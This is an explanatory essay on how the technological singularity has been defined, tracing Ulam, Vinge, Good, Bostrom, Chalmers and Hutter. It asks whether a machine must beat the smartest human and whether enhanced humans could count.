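# Defining the technological singularity: the smartest-human test and whether enhanced humans count

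## What the word singularity meant and what a definition must settle

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology produces an intelligence greater than that of human beings, causing a break in human history. Mathematicians and computer scientists raised the idea in the middle of the twentieth century, and philosophers, economists and novelists took it up later. They have never agreed on what the word means. Some writers use it for a period of extremely fast technical change, some for a date beyond which nobody can forecast, and some for the arrival of the greater intelligence itself. Whether a person with an improved brain could bring about a singularity, or only a machine could, depends on which meaning is used and how "greater than human" is defined.

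### Von Neumann's remark

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" for technology is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir by Stanislaw Ulam of his friend von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, who had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life. He wrote that humanity looked as if it were nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He described the conversation in a single sentence, in his own words, and did not date it or mention thinking machines.

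Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy makers by the computer scientist Amnon Eden on the dispute about the singularity, calls it von Neumann's "canonical definition". The sentence is a second-hand account of an impression and doesn't define anything. The phrase "essential singularity" has an exact sense in mathematics. A singularity of a function is a point where the function stops behaving regularly. In any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number, so it approaches no limit, not even infinity. Nobody can now tell whether von Neumann had that in mind or was just using a familiar word.

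Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, gave the word the sense that matters here. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Center co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) cited Ulam's report and commented that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not the creation of a superhuman intellect. Vinge considered the superhuman intellect essential. Nuclear weapons or a new source of energy might make it impossible for human affairs to go on as before, which would fit Ulam's sentence well enough, without involving any mind above the human level.

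### Three claims under one name

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to criticise it, so he asked people to comment on Vinge's concept alone. He invited 34 people, including the statistician I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian. Thirteen sent comments, though none of those four did, and Vinge replied. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join an open debate on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to extend human life and abilities through technology. Most of the thirteen were already interested in the idea, so the exchange was a better test of its clarity than of its plausibility.

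The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most useful comment on the question of definition. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) later reprinted it with seven of the other comments. Bostrom observed that different authors, and sometimes the same author on different occasions, used "the singularity" for at least three distinct things. *Verticality* is the claim that technological progress will become so fast that its curve looks almost vertical. *Unpredictability* is the claim that nobody can know before the event what will come after it. *Superintelligence* is the claim that minds far beyond the human will come into existence. Vinge appeared to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If progress turned vertical and superintelligence arrived, but the outcome proved predictable, it would be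 unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom regarded this as a purely verbal question, but one that people had to settle to avoid misunderstanding one another.

A decade later, Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings from the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. One of them, the inflexion point of a growth curve, is when progress stops speeding up, which is close to the opposite of what most people expect the word to mean. Sandberg nevertheless judged that the main groups were the ones Bostrom had noted: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. In an intelligence explosion, intelligent machines design better ones, which then design even better ones.

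Verticality can be defined mathematically. Suppose the stock of knowledge, X, grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. As Sandberg explains, φ = 1 gives exponential growth, which is finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, so the result is usually taken to mean that some other process must take over before that date.

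In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) draws the same contrast by comparing 1/(1 − t) with 2^t. The first expression equals 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and it has no value at t = 1. The second doubles with each unit of time and has a finite value at every t. Walsh notes that many people who forecast a singularity argue only for exponential growth, which contains no singularity. He adds that the speed of growth depends on the scale, since an exponential plotted on a logarithmic scale is a straight line. A definition based on speed must therefore name the quantity that is speeding up and the unit, but there is little agreement on either. Eden lists accounts that measure intelligence, computations per second for a fixed sum of money, economic growth, and the density of energy flow in physical and living systems.

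Critics in 1998 objected mainly to the claim that the world after the singularity would be unpredictable. Bostrom argued that if people can know nothing about that world, they have no reason to try to make it go well, because they can't foresee how their actions would affect it. He also thought the claim was false. The people who build a superintelligence would influence its values, for example, and its values would shape what it did with the world. Vinge then weakened the claim, saying that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, and Hanson, in a post to the list, found that hard to object to. But the revised claim is a weak criterion because it sets no threshold. It also describes what observers know rather than the event itself, so the same event could fail to count as a singularity if someone predicted it well enough.

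The remaining candidate is Superintelligence. In a passage quoted in Hanson's post, Vinge answered Bostrom that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, which makes the greater mind the cause and fast change a possible consequence. Hanson objected that most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman machines might well appear within the next billion years. He thought Vinge's view was radical because it had such machines arriving in a few decades and transforming the world within a few years after that. Hanson was surely right that the dates do much to make the idea startling, but they are forecasts about the event rather than part of its definition. Two people can mean exactly the same thing by "singularity" even if one expects superhuman minds in 2030 and the other in 3000.

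### Adding the claims together, or choosing one

Eden instead combines all three features in one formula, "Singularity = Acceleration + Discontinuity + Superintelligence". He holds that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share them. Acceleration is growth at an increasing pace in some quantity. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, which he pictures as the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond ours that IQ tests no longer measure anything about them.

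The formula resembles Bostrom's list, but Discontinuity is wider than Unpredictability because it combines a claim about history with a claim about knowledge. Eden also traces the word to black holes rather than mathematics, which seems doubtful because Ulam's "essential singularity" is a mathematician's phrase. Vinge gives both origins in his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), where he describes a place where some regularity is lost, as in mathematics, and draws an analogy with physics. He adds that nothing need become infinite.

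A formula of this kind excludes any forecast that lacks one ingredient, even if the forecast includes something extraordinary. In 2016 Walsh expected machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he argued that the singularity might never come, because he defined it as a runaway in which a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence grows exponentially. Vinge would have called the arrival of Walsh's machines a singularity. Eden's treatment of the physicist Eric Chaisson is similarly odd. Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the step would matter more, on a cosmic scale, than the earlier emergence of other complex systems. Eden presents this as a powerful argument against singularity hypotheses. If the definition concerned intelligence alone, Chaisson's view would support them.

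In some models, machines surpass human intelligence without any acceleration. In the one Sandberg calls linear takeover, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence follows the straight line a + bt and at some date crosses the human level. People might still be surprised, because they notice differences near their own level far more readily than differences a long way below it. Rapid progress is also possible without superintelligence. Bostrom's example in 1998 was mature nanotechnology, the manufacture of goods molecule by molecule, which he expected to make technical progress very fast by the standards of the day. He did not think it would amount to a singularity unless superintelligence came with it, and Vinge agreed.

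Since the claims can be true or false independently, it is better to let one of them define the word and treat the others as questions about what would follow. Greater-than-human intelligence is the natural choice because it either exists or does not. Bostrom eventually put the word "singularity" aside as too confused, and used more precise terms instead in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

### What "greater than human" leaves open

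A definition based on intelligence must still specify the standard of comparison, the range of tasks, the margin of superiority, and which candidates can qualify.

The yardstick is whatever the candidate has to beat. Walsh remarks that human intelligence is a spread of abilities, not a single point, and asks whether the level in question is some sort of average or that of the smartest human ever. A definition that requires more than the most capable people can do sets a smartest-human test. This test has two versions, since the candidate may have to beat the best single person or the best person in each field. Von Neumann has as strong a claim as anyone in the twentieth century to being the smartest human, yet according to Ulam he admired a few mathematicians for powers of intuition that he did not believe he had in the highest degree. In one of his last articles, he regretted that no one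 brain could have more than a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. A machine might outdo von Neumann at everything he did and still lose to specialists in the remaining two thirds. All humanity working together is a still higher bar, because specialists can pool what they know.

A definition must also settle which tasks count. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, but nobody considers it more intelligent than a person. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) requires superiority over the best human brains in practically every field. A definition could instead use a single task chosen for its consequences. The obvious choice is designing better AI, since an intelligence explosion depends on it. A system could have broad ability without that skill, or the skill without broad ability. Walsh argues that being able to do a task differs from being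 able to improve one's own intelligence at it. He points out that the deep-learning systems of 2016 had become much better at recognising speech, but people had made every improvement to deep learning itself. That may not be true of later systems, but the distinction holds whatever they can do.

A definition must settle how large the lead over humans has to be. Walsh and Eden both speak of orders of magnitude. But Eden also quotes a remark by Sandberg that supports a lower bar, that "a tiny increment in problem-solving ability and group coordination" is why humans left the other apes behind. If so small a step had such large effects, a slim lead over humans might be enough for another break in history. However, the cleverest person ever born must have slightly surpassed everyone before them, and no singularity followed. If the margin were very low, ordinary variation between people could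 satisfy the definition. A high margin is hard to specify because IQ measures how a person compares with other people, so "twice as intelligent" and "a thousand times" as intelligent have no meaning on that scale.

The remaining choice is who or what may count as the greater intelligence, and describing the options requires a few terms. In artificial intelligence (AI), machines perform tasks that require intelligence when people do them. Intelligence amplification (IA) uses technology to raise human intellectual performance, through means ranging from better computer interfaces to changes in the brain itself. A brain–computer interface is a device that passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. An upload is a computer emulation of a particular human brain.

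Eden holds that people who argue about "the singularity" often have different candidates in mind without noticing it. Some picture machines that surpass humanity, usually as a threat, and others picture enhanced people who leave disease and old age behind, usually as a hope. He blames much of the confusion on this ambiguity. The division between AI and IA is less neat than his two pictures suggest. An upload, for example, runs entirely on a computer but reproduces a person's mind. Vinge counted machines, networks and enhanced people as candidates, and if a network counts, it is natural to ask whether a company does too, since it also joins many minds and machines.

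Counting enhanced people also makes it unclear whom candidates should be measured against. If a woman with an implant outthinks everyone who has ever lived and is still human, she is now the smartest human, so she can't have surpassed the smartest human. A definition can avoid this problem by comparing candidates with unenhanced people, but then it must specify whether an implant, an altered gene, a drug or a notebook makes a person enhanced.

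## Good's ultraintelligent machine: better than any person, however clever

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, wrote a definition that discussions of the singularity usually include. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Some quotations omit this condition. Good thought it more likely than not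 that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

### The clauses of the definition

Good (1965) measured the ultraintelligent machine against "any man however clever", a standard he reached in stages. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the explosion requires only a machine "good enough" to design a better one, with no comparison to the cleverest people. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described a progression from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby, and then to "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this last machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The 1965 wording replaces the example of Newton with a general standard. "Any man" is naturally read as including the dead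 as well as the living, but the phrase doesn't settle whether it also includes cleverer people yet to be born.

In 1962, Good considered a human route to an explosive development in the arts and sciences. He wrote that specially bred men and women would be the main hope for it if machines met a ceiling on their intelligence, but he thought such a ceiling unlikely. His later definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers only machines, so specially bred people could not meet it, though they might count among the clever people the machine has to surpass.

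Good's phrase "all the intellectual activities" covers art and politics, but not physical strength or dexterity. His 1962 essay describes machines that would not have met this definition. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of their work would seem "uninspired by gifted human standards". Good regarded such machines as the disappointing outcome, although he expected them to transform research and trade.

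"Far surpass" is the vaguest part of the definition, because it sets a margin without giving a unit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's reworking of Good's argument, treats speed and intelligence as independent. On his view, a gain in speed with no other relevant change isn't a gain in intelligence, so a machine that only thought faster than people would not far surpass them. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, is less sure that the two are so separate. He asks whether one of two programs with identical behaviour is more intelligent because it runs faster, but he also points out that a faster agent has more time to think before each decision and should decide better.

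Good seems to have thought that a machine better than any person would cost little more than one of ordinary ability. In 1962 he guessed that giving a machine the latent intelligence of the baby Newton, rather than that of an ordinary baby, would add a small percentage to the cost. By 1965, answering an objection from B. V. Bowden, he granted that a machine of only ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but suggested that an ultraintelligent one might be built for twice the cost. If either guess is roughly right, a machine that matches the average person and one that outdoes Newton would arrive close together. Choosing one or the other as the test would then hardly affect the date, though it would still affect how to classify any machine in between.

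### Why the machine has to beat the best designers

Suppose the best human engineers can build a machine of quality 100 and no better, and they build it, while an average engineer could manage only 60. If the machine designs only as well as the average engineer, its designs will be much worse than itself, and there will be no further improvement. If it designs better than the best engineers, it can build something better than their best design, which is the machine itself. The new machine might have a quality of perhaps 110, and the same reasoning then applies to it. A machine that designs better than the average engineer, but no better than the best, could not build anything better than itself.

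This argument has a gap, because teams design computers. A machine could outdo each member of the team that built it and still be unable to match what they did together. Good's definition compares the machine with individuals, but his inference requires comparing it with whoever built it. His requirement that the machine "far" surpass any person may close the gap, and so may copying the machine. Good expected in 1962 that machines would communicate closely enough to act as one, which would give them an advantage over human committees, which rely on slow speech. He added that if the links were tight enough, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition. Copying is a reasonable answer in practice, but relying on it means accepting that the comparison is between two groups.

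An explosion also doesn't strictly require a machine that surpasses the best designers. Chalmers allows that a system far below the human level overall could start one if it could improve itself or design better successors. Thousands of cheap copies of a middling machine might also find improvements by persistence. Whether they would depends on their cost and number, and the 1959 phrase "good enough" leaves the question open. The advantage of the 1965 definition is that it implies the machine can improve on itself, given the time and materials its makers had.

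### Whether skill at design would be enough

Good's inference depends only on a machine's ability to design machines. A machine that outdid everyone at this and was hopeless at everything else could still produce a better designer, which could then produce an even better one. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) tells a story based on this idea, in which a group called the Omegas builds an AI, Prometheus, that lags far behind people in areas such as social skills but is extraordinary at programming AI systems. The Omegas chose this strategy because Good's argument had convinced them. Prometheus is fictional, so it isn't evidence of what anyone can build, but it illustrates how a machine could start the process that made Good interested in ultraintelligence without being ultraintelligent in his sense.

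There are two other reasons for the word "all". First, it guarantees that the machine is better than people at design. A definition that required superiority at only most activities could include poor designers, and we could not conclude anything about the machines they would build. Second, it excludes machines with narrow ability. Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the chess computer, which might be the best player on Earth but can do nothing else.

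The other reason is Good's conclusion that people would never need to invent anything again. A series of machines, each better than the last at designing machines, would not make human invention unnecessary unless the later ones were also better at chemistry, medicine and other fields. Programming ability might rise without limit while the ability to solve scientific or social problems, or to wage war or make peace, stayed the same, a danger Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Good avoided this problem for the first machine by requiring it to surpass people at everything. He did not show that later machines would keep the same breadth, although a designer with every human skill would presumably know what to aim for.

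Under Good's definition, a single exception can disqualify a machine. An editor's note to the 1962 essay suggests that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields, because they could take clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor had psychical research in mind. Even so, if some human skill did depend on such experiences, a machine that lacked it would fail the definition even if it had transformed every other science.

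### A worked example

Suppose that intellectual activity consisted of three fields and that the world contained three people, whose abilities can be scored out of 100.

| | Mathematics | Negotiation | Engineering | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 95 | 40 | 60 | 65.0 |
| Negotiator | 50 | 90 | 55 | 65.0 |
| Engineer | 60 | 50 | 92 | 67.3 |
| Average of the three people | 68.3 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
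| Best person in each field | 95 | 90 | 92 | 92.3 |
| Machine | 85 | 80 | 85 | 83.3 |

The machine beats the average in every field. Its mean score of 83.3 is 16 points above the engineer's, which is the highest of the three people's, and it beats each person in two fields out of three. But it scores below the mathematician at mathematics, the negotiator at negotiation and the engineer at engineering, so it fails Good's test in every field. The engineering result matters for his argument because, if engineering stands for the design of machines, the engineer still does it better, and there is no reason to expect the machine to improve on the engineer's work.

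Under Good's wording, comparing the machine with the best single person is equivalent to comparing it with the best person in each field. Write M(a) for the machine's score at activity a, and p(a) for a person's. Good requires M(a) > p(a) for every person p and every activity a, which means M(a) must exceed the highest human score at each a. The two versions of the smartest-human test differ only if people are ranked by an overall score. In that case, the engineer is the smartest human, with 67.3, and the machine scores well above that.

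If the three people work together and give each problem to whoever is best at it, the team scores 95, 90 and 92. For problems within one field, the team is therefore no harder to beat than the best individual, which is the standard Good set. The team is harder to beat when a task draws on several fields at once. A large bridge, for example, requires calculation, negotiation and construction. If the project goes only as well as its weakest part, the mathematician working alone scores 40, the other two score 50 each, the machine scores 80 and the team scores 90. The machine beats every individual by at least 30 points but loses to the team by 10.

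A team may also do better or worse than its best member. Imagine a later machine that scores 96, 91 and 93. It surpasses every person at everything, but only by one point each time, so it doesn't surpass them by far. If the mathematician's colleagues catch enough mistakes to lift the team's mathematics to 98, even this machine falls short of the three together. If poor communication instead costs the team 15 points on the bridge, its score drops to 75 and the first machine beats it. The level a machine must exceed to surpass a group therefore depends on how well the members cooperate as well as on how clever they are. Hutter sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the intelligence of the result, so one can't find the level of all humanity by adding up individuals.

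### Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers distinguishes levels of intelligence that Good's definition combines. He uses AI to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is far beyond that, and he suggests a gap at least as large as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. Good's phrase "far surpass" requires more than AI+, but his argument about machine design applies to any AI+. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so that the rest of his argument doesn't depend on settling whether the machine is conscious.

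He sets the human baseline by current standards, so people with brain implants don't raise the level that AI+ must exceed. He also counts a thinking system with non-biological parts as artificial, so a person with a good enough implant would be AI+.

The argument has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Chalmers allows centuries for the first and decades for each of the others. All three hold only if there are no "defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of inclination or active prevention.

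The second premise covers the gap between the average person and the smartest. Chalmers supports it with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If a learning algorithm produced a machine of average human intelligence, a better algorithm or more learning time would probably produce a smarter one. Chalmers notes that ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because it creates human-level intelligence but doing it better doesn't make the children smarter. Copying brains more accurately isn't extendible either, since a perfect copy of an average brain is still average. An opponent could also argue that humans are already at the limit of intelligence, or that we can create intelligence up to our own level but no higher. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible but doesn't claim to refute them.

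The third premise is the explosion itself. It rests on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain starts at 10% and halves with each generation, intelligence grows by only about 21% in total, even over infinitely many generations. Both cases begin with a machine that surpasses its makers, but only the first leads to an explosion.

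Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects even among people, and contrasts Turing, whose work led to the computer, with an average person, whose work would have led to nothing important. Hanson had offered contrary evidence in 1998, observing that better computers and communications had for decades made engineers "smarter" in effect without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, because the design tasks had become harder too. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad also finds the growth assumptions undersupported and argues that Chalmers's defence doesn't meet the case for scepticism. The hypothesis Thorstad attacks uses a different standard from Good's, since it concerns machines that are orders of magnitude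 more intelligent than the average human.

Hanson's evidence doesn't seem to measure what Chalmers needs, since the engineers' tools had not made them better than the best designers at designing their own replacements, but it does show that proportionality can't be taken for granted. These disputes are also about what an AI+ would go on to do, not whether a given machine is one. Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for the explosion, so he would not count an AI+ that never produced anything better than itself as a singularity, though a definition based on greater-than-human intelligence would.

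### Whether minds can be ranked on one scale

Terms such as AI+ assume that one can compare the intelligence of very different systems. Hanson doubted this in 1998, when he criticised Vinge's suggestion that posthuman minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. The comparison places creatures on a single scale, each unable to understand those well above it, and Hanson thought this ignored the many dimensions of intelligence. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to have no capacity for abstract thought, whereas people have that capacity and could use it to study minds more capable than their own. Kelly went further in *The AI Cargo Cult: The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), arguing that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence is not a single dimension.

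Good's definition is less vulnerable to this objection than most, because it compares the machine with people separately in each activity, such as mathematics or negotiation, instead of adding the activities together. In the worked example, the first machine's superiority depends on the weights. With equal weights it outscores everyone, but if mathematics counts for 90% of intelligence and the other fields for 5% each, the mathematician scores 90.5 and the machine 84.75. The later machine, with 96, 91 and 93, beats all three people under any weights, so even someone who denies that general intelligence exists can agree that this machine surpasses those people.

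Kelly's objection does cast doubt on whether every candidate can be ranked. A machine that is better than a person at some things and worse at others is neither above nor below that person on Good's terms, and real machines might always be like this if getting better in one field made them worse in another. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, lists a version of this problem as a research topic: whether agents might tend to be good at predicting economies but not astronomical events. If every machine had such a weakness, nobody would ever build an ultraintelligent machine, but Good's definition would still have a clear meaning.

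Chalmers also does without a scale, by replacing intelligence with two capacities. The first, G, must be self-amplifying: a system with more of it can create another with still more, increasing it by at least the same proportion. His example is programming ability. The second, H, is something people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, and it must be possible to reach any level of H by raising G far enough.

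Let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can create. If people have a G of 100 and can create a system with a G of 110, the new system has 1.1 times our G. By assumption, its G′ is then at least 1.1 times ours, so it can create a system at 121. That system can create one at 133.1, and the series continues for as long as the assumption holds. G explodes, and H rises with it. This reasoning makes no reference to intelligence, but it requires a measure of G on which ratios make sense.

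Whether G is linked to H remains an open question for each capacity. Chalmers finds it easier to believe that an explosion would extend to the ability to do science than to the capacity to be happy. He adds that the link can be indirect, since a brilliant designer could create happy systems without being happy. He also calls the first creator "us", which leaves unclear whether he means an individual or a team. If he means everyone who contributes to building an AI, the first machine must exceed their combined programming ability, which is a higher bar than exceeding the most intelligent human.

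Hutter thinks this approach is clever but that it avoids saying what intelligence is. He cites a collection of more than 70 definitions and defends one of them: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Its mathematical form gives every agent a number between 0 and 1, which is the agent's expected performance averaged over all environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. So a single scale can at least be defined, but it is a different test from Good's. An average lets strength in some environments make up for weakness in others, so the first machine in the example would do well on Hutter's test.

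Hutter also shows that the size of one program's lead over another depends on the scale used. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, I, rises steadily towards 1, the level of perfect play, with no explosion. If one measures it instead by 1/(1 − I), a program at 0.9 scores 10, a program at 0.999 scores 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as play approaches perfection, though the programs and their order are unchanged. Chalmers accepts the general point, and says that if his argument succeeds on one measure, there will almost certainly be another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence. Changing the scale in this way never alters which of two programs is ahead, so it creates a problem for the word "far" in Good's definition but not for "surpass".

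## Vinge's four routes: machines, networks and enhanced people

Good's definition covers only machines, but Vinge extended the idea of an intellect beyond the human to networks and to people themselves. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 2001 interview in which he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It had occurred to him that if anyone ever produced an intelligence equal to a human one, things would soon be very different, because people would no longer provide the creative impetus. He then wrote a piece of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. He calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

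The *Omni* piece predicted that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own", and that history would then pass through a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Vinge thought science-fiction writers already faced this problem, because a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

"Create" suggests something new and separate from its makers. In the 1993 NASA paper, Vinge instead referred to "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence" and listed four ways it might happen. An entity can be a machine, a person or a combination of the two. Vinge had been writing about enhanced minds since 1966, when he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence is raised to a human level.

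Neither the *Omni* prediction nor the 1993 definition specifies which humans the entity must surpass. Vinge was clearer in a 1995 *Wired* article, excerpted by Elon University, where he described machines "even smarter than any human", which is the smartest-human test. In notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) wrote that people might "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. That is about as demanding as Good's "all the intellectual activities". A woman whose implant made her the best mathematician in history, but no better than before at anything else, might count as greater than human under the 1993 definition but would not under the 2010 one. Vinge gave no sign that he meant to make the definition stricter.

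### Which candidate each route admits

The first route on the 1993 list is a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Good also had a machine alone in mind, but he did not require it to be awake. On a strict reading, Vinge's wording excludes an unconscious machine that outdoes everyone at everything. Vinge put "awake" in quotation marks and did not define it, and by 1998 he no longer thought that the conscious part had to be the superior part. Replying to Hanson, he imagined a superhuman whose self-aware part was no deeper than a person, but which could draw on an enormous amount of unconscious work, like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

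The second route is a large computer network that "wakes up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity, possibly together with its users. No individual user has to become smarter. In 1993, Vinge thought the Internet might bring on the singularity before anything else did. He gave the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, much of the credit for keeping computer systems from breaking under their own complexity. But Usenet had not woken up, and this route requires that. Collective intelligence alone is not enough, since Vinge's 2005 talk called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", and by that standard the singularity would have happened long ago.

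Vinge later doubted the condition. In comments he added to the essay in 2003, reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he asked whether a compound of humanity and technology would be self-aware at all. He suggested that intelligence may require self-awareness only within a limited range of sizes. If so, a network could be superhuman without being self-aware, and it would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary cooperation of many people.

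On the third route, interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that "users may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". The candidate for superhuman intelligence is now the user, a particular person. The fourth route is biology, which "may find ways to improve upon the natural human intellect". Its candidate is a person with an altered brain and no machine attached. Taken alone, this wording is far too broad, because it would include a drug that helped slow learners reach the average. Only the phrase "greater than human intelligence", in the sentence that introduces the list, excludes such a drug.

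Vinge gradually stopped treating biology as a separate route. In 1993 he wrote that the other three routes depended largely on better computer hardware, and in 2003 he added that biology did too, indirectly. In 2005 he treated biology as a form of intelligence amplification. His 2010 list has AI, intelligence amplification, networks plus humanity, and "Digital Gaia", in which networked sensors and processors fill people's bodies and all the objects they make. He remarked that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context. This was a judgement about which technology would lead to superhuman intelligence, and a person with altered genes who outthought everyone would presumably still have counted.

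### Why superhumanity and not speed

Vinge treated rapid progress as a by-product of greater intelligence, and supported this by comparing three kinds of problem-solver. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the world. People can run "what ifs" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. An intellect that ran such simulations much faster still would be as different from people as people are from other animals.

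Without one, he thought, rapid progress would end. There would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", much like the future Gunther Stent described in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Vinge told Bostrom in 1998 that tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off.

Vinge half-jokingly described this failure with "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. If hardware doubles in power every two years, it improves about a thousandfold in 20 years and a millionfold in 40, but the second 20 years raise the limit on software's effectiveness by no more than the first 20 did. Computing power would rise steeply without producing a greater mind. In 2003 he thought the strongest argument against the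 singularity was that people might never learn to organise powerful hardware so that it behaved in a superhuman way.

If superhumanity is the essence of the singularity, a single enhanced person who outthought everyone who had ever lived would satisfy the definition, even if she spent her life composing chess problems and changed almost nothing. Vinge would probably have answered that others like her would soon follow. He argued in 1993 that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of each advance are so great that banning it only ensures that somebody else achieves it first.

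### The PhD at the workstation

Vinge also wrote in 1993 that "the team of a PhD human and good computer workstation" could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test, even without a network connection. He gave this as an example of intelligence amplification already under way. He thought every improvement in people's ability to find or share information was in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. But he placed the singularity in the future, so these increases must have fallen short of it, and he did not explain why.

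One reason may be that the test is too easy. Suppose it has 60 questions and the best unaided people answer 58 correctly. A PhD with a computer could beat them by at most two questions, because the test can't measure ability beyond a perfect score. That score would not show whether the PhD and computer together could outdo the same people at finding new theorems or running a government.

The smartest-human test also depends on which tools the people used for comparison may have. In a post from the Extropians debate, collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan called paper an important cognitive enhancement because external memory frees part of the brain for creativity and criticism. He also described how engineers use one chip to design a faster one, which then helps them design a faster one still. He doubted that anyone could design current chips without their predecessors,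 at least not in two years, but saw no reason why this loop should be explosive rather than merely exponential. If enhanced humans are compared with unaided people, an engineer with a computer, or even a scholar with a notebook, may have passed the test generations ago. The PhD at the workstation no longer stands out if the comparison is with the best people using the best tools available to them.

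Vinge's word "team" suggests another explanation. Near the end of the 1993 paper, he speculated about rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth between them, or how much information they exchange each second. A PhD using a screen and keyboard exchanges far less information with a workstation than the parts of a brain exchange with each other. Under such a rule, the person and the workstation are separate things that cooperate, and neither is superhuman. Vinge did not apply the rule to this case, but it fits his wording, and Good had taken a similar view of closely linked machines.

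### How intimate an interface has to be

The interface route requires the user to become superhumanly intelligent, not just to produce superhuman answers. If a clerk types questions into a machine that surpasses everyone and copies out its answers, nobody would call the clerk superhuman, and the machine already qualifies by itself. A direct connection to the brain isn't enough either. Vinge thought that a brain link carrying only 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims who otherwise had to select from menus, but such a link wouldn't make them more intelligent.

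A faster link to the brain would not by itself let people understand information faster. Vinge estimated that a connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second. At that rate, a page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take about a fortieth of a second to send, compared with four minutes at 100 bits per second. But sighted people already use the optic nerve, and they cannot understand a page in a fortieth of a second. Vinge saw that adding a fast connection to the brain's existing paths would be far harder than taking one of them over, and that a grid of receivers in the brain "certainly won't do it". He suggested experiments on animal embryos, in which the brain would have access to simulated neural structures as it formed.

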